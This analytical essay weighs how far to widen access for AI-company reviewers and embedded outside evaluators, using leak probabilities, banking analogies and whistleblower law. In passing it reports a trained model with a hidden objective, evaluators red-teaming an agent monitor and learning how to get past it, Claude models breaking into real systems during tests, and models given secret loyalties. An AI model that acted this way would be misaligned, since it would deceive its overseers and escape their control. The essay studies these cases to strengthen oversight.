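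The second checker's access must also comply with data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, requires organisations to keep it secure, and forbids them to make it accessible by default to an indefinite number of people. Police work mostly comes under a separate directive with similar principles. The GDPR allows a second checker when the law demands one, because the check is then necessary. But it gives the organisation a reason to stop at two, and to show each match only to the two people handling it, not all twenty on the rota.

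It can also limit what the two people see. To compare two faces at the company entrance in the earlier example, a checker needs only the two photographs. The company could hide the name, place and time until both had answered, and then show those details only to the guard who has to act. A checker might still recognise the face, but would have much less information to sell.

### Limiting what reviewers can leak

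Hiding the name and the place is a form of redaction, which lowers the risk from view access. It works well for comparing faces but badly for judging conversations, because when a user threatens someone, the target's name and address may be what shows that the threat is serious. Redaction also removes less than it seems to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models guessed details such as the location, income and sex of Reddit users from their posts, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, and that common anonymisation tools did little to prevent it. A reviewer could use a chatbot to guess similar details from a redacted file.

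One compromise would be to hide personal details at first and let a reviewer uncover them only with a colleague's approval. This would extend the two-person rule, which normally restricts actions, to viewing information. It would slow down the cases that need the details, and the colleague could approve without learning them.

Splitting the material gives each reviewer only part of it, as the IAEA recommends for sensitive information. But if a user asks about a toxic gas on Monday and the ventilation of a concert hall on Thursday, two reviewers who each see one question may pass both, while a reviewer who saw both would be alarmed. Splitting is therefore safer for grading single answers than for spotting plots. The evidence for it is mostly that security agencies have long relied on it, and Bunn and Sagan describe how it can fail. In one case, neither of two offices in an FBI-led task force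 was monitoring an army psychiatrist's emails to an extremist, because each thought the other was doing so. The psychiatrist, Nidal Hasan, went on to shoot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009.

Secure rooms make it harder to carry material out. The IAEA suggests that nuclear sites treat phones and other devices with cameras as prohibited items. In 2019 The Verge reported that moderators who worked for a Facebook contractor in Phoenix had to leave their phones in lockers and could not keep pens or paper at their desks. A rule like that, if enforced, might have stopped the TaskUs employee who photographed customers' records, but it does not stop people from remembering what they read. Secure rooms also rule out working from home, which would shrink the pool of reviewers and might exclude the doctor or chemist whose judgement a difficult case needs. No study seems to have measured how many leaks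 such rooms prevent.

Logging makes a leak easier to trace and so riskier for the leaker, although it hides nothing. The IAEA wants operators to record who opened sensitive information and when, and to protect the record from alteration. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied 444 employees of a large American hospital who had opened patients' records without authorisation. About half received a warning by email, and 2 per cent of those warned did it again, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. So a log seems to deter people once they know that somebody reads it. But curious hospital staff are easier to deter than someone paid by a criminal gang. Logging may also lead reviewers who fear an awkward question to avoid opening earlier messages that would explain a case.

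### Making reviewers harder to corrupt

Random assignment makes it harder to bribe the right person. If a system sends each case to one of 50 reviewers at random, an attacker who has bribed one of them has a 2 per cent chance of getting that reviewer. If two must approve and the attacker has bribed two, the chance of getting both is one in 1,225. An attacker who can resubmit the same request 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of reaching a single bribed reviewer at least once, so the system should send repeats back to whoever refused the first one. Random assignment also stops reviewers from looking up a neighbour or a celebrity, provided they can't search the files themselves.

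Random assignment is harder when the work needs expertise. If only three of the 50 reviewers read Vietnamese, a Vietnamese conversation has to go to one of the three, and the attacker's chance rises from one in 50 to one in three. The best evidence for random assignment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) arranged for pollution auditors to be assigned to factories at random, instead of being chosen and paid by the factories. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. But they were also paid from a central fund and had some of their readings checked, so random assignment accounts for only part of the improvement.

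Rotation has a similar purpose: it breaks up the friendships that worry the IAEA and gives a briber less time to build a relationship. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-corruption Policy* (2004), the economist Klaus Abbink compared bribery games that kept the same briber and official together with games that formed new pairs each round. Rotation significantly reduced both bribes and the harmful decisions they led to. But new partners may work together less smoothly, and reviewers who keep changing subjects never get to know any of them well.

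Rotating partners and replacing staff can both break up friendships between reviewers, but replacing staff increases the risk of leaks because more people see the material. If ten reviewers draw a new partner at random each week, each works with any given colleague about one week in nine, and only ten people see the material. Replacing all ten every six months would expose it to forty people over two years.

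Requiring *k* of *n* reviewers to approve protects decisions but not secrets, and it causes delay. The system could keep the votes independent by hiding each reviewer's name and answer from the others until all have voted. Assigning reviewers at random would also help, because a compromised reviewer would not know who else has the case and could be recruited.

The IAEA also suggests that operators set up false targets on their computer systems and watch for anyone who tries to reach them. An AI developer could adapt this with almost no extra work for reviewers by planting an invented conversation in each reviewer's queue, with a phone number that appears nowhere else. A call to that number would show whose copy had leaked. With 500 reviewers and one such call in a year, the rate of detected leaks would be 0.2 per cent. This would be a minimum, because many stolen files never lead to a call.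 It would still be a better estimate of *q* than a survey or a list of famous scandals, because the developer would know exactly how many reviewers had the chance to leak.

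## Outside evaluators with inside access, and the case for more witnesses

AI developers have begun to let outsiders in to check them, which gives more people access to company secrets. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, now has "employee-like access" at the company. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, wrote that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They work on company equipment in company offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

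OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by trial and reward. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

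Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

METR already had rules for keeping other people's secrets. It checks the backgrounds and references of the people it hires, then trains them with mock questioning about things they must not reveal (METR, 2026). Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and everyone refers to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR controls which programs can run on its computers. It also warns staff that saying they don't have access to one thing can give away what they do have access to.

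### The fear that evaluators will carry secrets out

The developers are the most worried about wide access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies feared that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals. Companies hoping to sell shares at enormous valuations also have a reason to hide bad findings, so outsiders can't easily tell why something was redacted.

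The risk that six evaluators add depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 employees know it, adding six evaluators raises the chance of a leak from 63.2 to 63.5 per cent. If only ten employees know it, adding six raises the chance from 1 to 1.6 per cent. The evaluators therefore add little risk for ordinary internal documents, but they raise the risk by more than half for a closely guarded training method.

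Attackers can also get in through an evaluator's own computers, as the contractor's login in the Mythos case showed. In August METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems. In one, in March, somebody stole a key to publicly available AI models from an app that a researcher had accidentally left open to the internet. The thief used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The researcher had no sensitive access, so the key did not give the thief access to anything secret.

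In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins, possibly to gain access to the most advanced AI models. Around the same time, a flaw in METR's public website could have let an attacker reach unpublished data, including some sensitive outputs that METR had stored there by mistake. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never found it. Evaluators who work on a developer's own laptops avoid part of this danger, because the material can stay on the developer's systems.

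Reuters reported two other precautions under discussion. Developers might have employees watch the evaluators work. That could catch someone copying files, much as a two-person rule would, but an employee is less likely to tell an evaluator about a problem while a colleague is listening. Developers might also forbid anyone embedded at one company to work at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, but METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff would have to keep secrets from each other.

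### What evaluators miss from outside

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for giving auditors more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it, which makes it easier to find behaviour that ordinary questions would not reveal. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents and training data. They thought developers could limit leaks with technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors test a model without being able to copy it.

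A small experiment supports giving outside evaluators deeper access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. One failure is weak evidence, and the training data may have mattered more than the weights. If so, a developer could improve an audit considerably by sharing the data but not the weights, which would give no one the chance to steal the model.

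Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company long before the public can use it. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

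*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited check of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Developers can use these levels to match access to the claim they want to support, instead of giving everyone full access.

METR's *Updates* reports that in March 2026 a single member of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI with a similar result. These three people also learned how to get past the monitors, which a compromised insider would want to know. But the weaknesses already existed, and the developers could not have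 fixed them without knowing about them.

Preparing material for an outside evaluator can also uncover missed problems. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling material for METR found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The same outside partner had built all four tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, so outsiders also helped cause the problem.

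### What METR saw and what it could publish

On 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had worked under older terms. They had read Anthropic's internal version of the August risk report but did not have employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing.

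Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that appeared only in the internal version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

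Those examples are still secret, so the public knows that three people who read them became more worried but can't judge whether they were right to. Even so, adding only a few readers revealed much more than anyone could have learned from the public version.

A second review followed in November, with access to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This time METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR had included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), after Anthropic,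 Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Such a statement lets a developer protect a trade secret without misleading readers about how much the findings depend on it.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI similarly bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and they let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But they are stricter about what Apollo learns from talking to employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. An employee who tells Apollo about a cover-up would therefore need to bring documents or point to where they are.

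Ajeya Cotra wants to rely less on trusted readers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for auditors simply to verify a company's claims, and that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. Anthropic answers that publishing some evidence would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Both points can be right about different documents. The case for embedded evaluators is strongest when evidence would be dangerous to publish, and there may be less such evidence than companies claim.

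### Evaluators who depend on the company they check

An evaluator can be compromised without leaking anything. If it might lose income or access over a harsh report, it has a reason to soften the report, and its judgement then serves the developer instead of the public.

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting company Accenture falls short of these criteria. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluations, though Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better.

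METR is less exposed to financial pressure. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, including for its research, and it could not do much of its work without them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it has given them. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and notes that an accountant with such ties might not be allowed to do the audit.

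Developers do sometimes withhold access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. But METR seems willing to offend developers in its published work. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but an evaluator doesn't need that power to embarrass a company.

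Several evaluators protect against dependence only if they check the same thing. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of softening a serious finding. If four studied the same question and decided independently, all four would soften the finding less than 1 per cent of the time. At OpenAI, the assessors mostly study different subjects, so on many questions the chance would stay at 30 per cent. The four would also not be deciding independently if they were all afraid of losing access.

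Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and banking offers better evidence than AI does so far. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied American savings banks whose regulator lost many of its examiners when it moved its office in 1983. With less supervision, the banks grew faster and made more risky property loans. Examiners seem to restrain banks, but they have to be in the right place. In 2012 The New York Times reported that about 110 examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none worked in the unit whose trades later lost more than $6 billion.

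Examiners can also get too close to a bank. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed her after seven months. Segarra said that her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why she lost her job, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and a security manager would call her an insider threat for doing so. The public learned how deferential some of her colleagues were only because reporters used those recordings in 2014.

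Bank examiners have legal powers and do not need the bank's permission to return, so they should be harder to capture than METR or Accenture. AI developers could pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the evaluators, an arrangement that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest.

### When the danger is at the top

In the cases so far, an organisation's leaders wanted to protect something it owned. If the leaders themselves are the danger, keeping the number of insiders small protects them.

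Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, described the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they could refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of a KGB special unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could do the work of such people. The head of an AI company might keep the most capable systems for a small group, or give a model a secret loyalty. They recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties and making sure that no small group has sole use of dangerous abilities, both of which require more people to have access.

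The formula for leaks then works in the public's favour, because more insiders make it more likely that someone will report a serious abuse. If each of *n* insiders has a chance *w* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ. Grimes's estimates already rest partly on insiders who reported abuses, such as Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed bad forensic work at the FBI. Those calculations treat his disclosure as a failure of secrecy, but it helped the defendants.

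One report may not be enough, as Hagen pointed out about the people who spoke out before Snowden, so the table also gives the chance that at least two insiders report. The table assumes that *w* is 5 per cent. The last column also assumes that leaders attempt a serious abuse in one year out of a hundred, that a single report stops it, and that each insider has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a harmful leak. It shows how many times worse than a leak the abuse must be to justify adding one more insider.

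| Insiders | At least one reports | At least two report | How much worse the abuse must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% | 25 times |
| 10 | 40% | 9% | 30 times |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 46 times |
| 50 | 92% | 72% | 157 times |

A coup is surely more than 157 times as bad as the leak of a trade secret, so on these figures it would be worth letting more than fifty people see what the leaders are doing. But a team that reads users' private conversations may not be able to see any abuse by the leaders, in which case adding people would only increase the risk of leaks.

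These figures assume that insiders decide independently, but a leader who is planning something will choose people who don't. Ten loyalists who each have a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting would together have only about a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan. A few witnesses chosen by someone else could be more likely to expose it than dozens of hand-picked employees. This is another reason for an outside body to assign evaluators, since Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own.

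Witnesses don't need to see everything. An evaluator could notice a leader misusing a powerful model by reading the record of what senior staff ask it to do and of any changes to its training, without seeing users' conversations or being able to copy the weights. The principle of least access can therefore apply to witnesses too, as long as the leaders do not decide what access is necessary.

Some employees already act as a check. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that a small group of researchers at OpenAI and other companies has been challenging executives and shaping policy. These researchers have influence because the companies need their skills. If AI takes over more of the research, their influence will probably shrink, and fewer people will be in a position to notice an abuse. Replacing people with machines, which Schneier and the NSA favoured as a defence against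 leakers, has the same drawback.

The law protects some of these witnesses. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI developers from punishing employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. It protects reports to managers, the state attorney general and federal authorities, but not to newspapers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Evaluators employed by METR and raters employed by a contractor are probably not covered. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers the staff of contractors and suppliers, and the AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of the AI Act itself.

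Anthropic has an internal policy for reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting the people who report them. Such a policy helps when a middle manager breaks the rules, but it helps much less when the people who would receive the report are breaking them.

### Evidence that could change minds

A developer that fears leaks should want to know how often embedded evaluators cause them, but it will learn very little in the first year. Even if none of the six METR staff leaks anything in that year, the true annual rate could be as high as 39 per cent per person, because at that rate there would still be about a one in twenty chance of no leaks. Ruling out an annual rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 evaluator-years without a leak. Developers could reach that total sooner by pooling their records, and planted documents would help them detect leaks that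 nobody reports. If evaluators leak several times as often as employees with the same access, people who favour wide access should accept tighter limits.

People who think limited access weakens audits could test this by repeating the hidden-goal experiment with many more teams, randomly assigned to different levels of access. If teams with only documents and logs did as well as teams with weights, developers could keep the weights to themselves without reducing safety. If the teams without weights did much worse, security staff would have to explain why the risk of leaks mattered more than the dangers those teams missed.

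Critics such as Gyges fear that evaluators depend too much on developers for access. The best evidence would be what happens to that access after a damning report. If a developer renews an evaluator's access several times after bad publicity, dependence is probably a smaller problem than these critics fear. If access shrinks each time, they are right, whatever reason the developer gives.

The hardest number to estimate is *w*, the chance that an insider reports the boss. Companies already send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. With the board's approval, an AI developer could run a similar drill. A senior manager would ask employees, one at a time, to switch off a monitoring system without telling anyone, and the developer would count how many refuse and how many report the request. The manager should have power over the employees' careers, because employees might report a colleague's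 boss more readily than their own.
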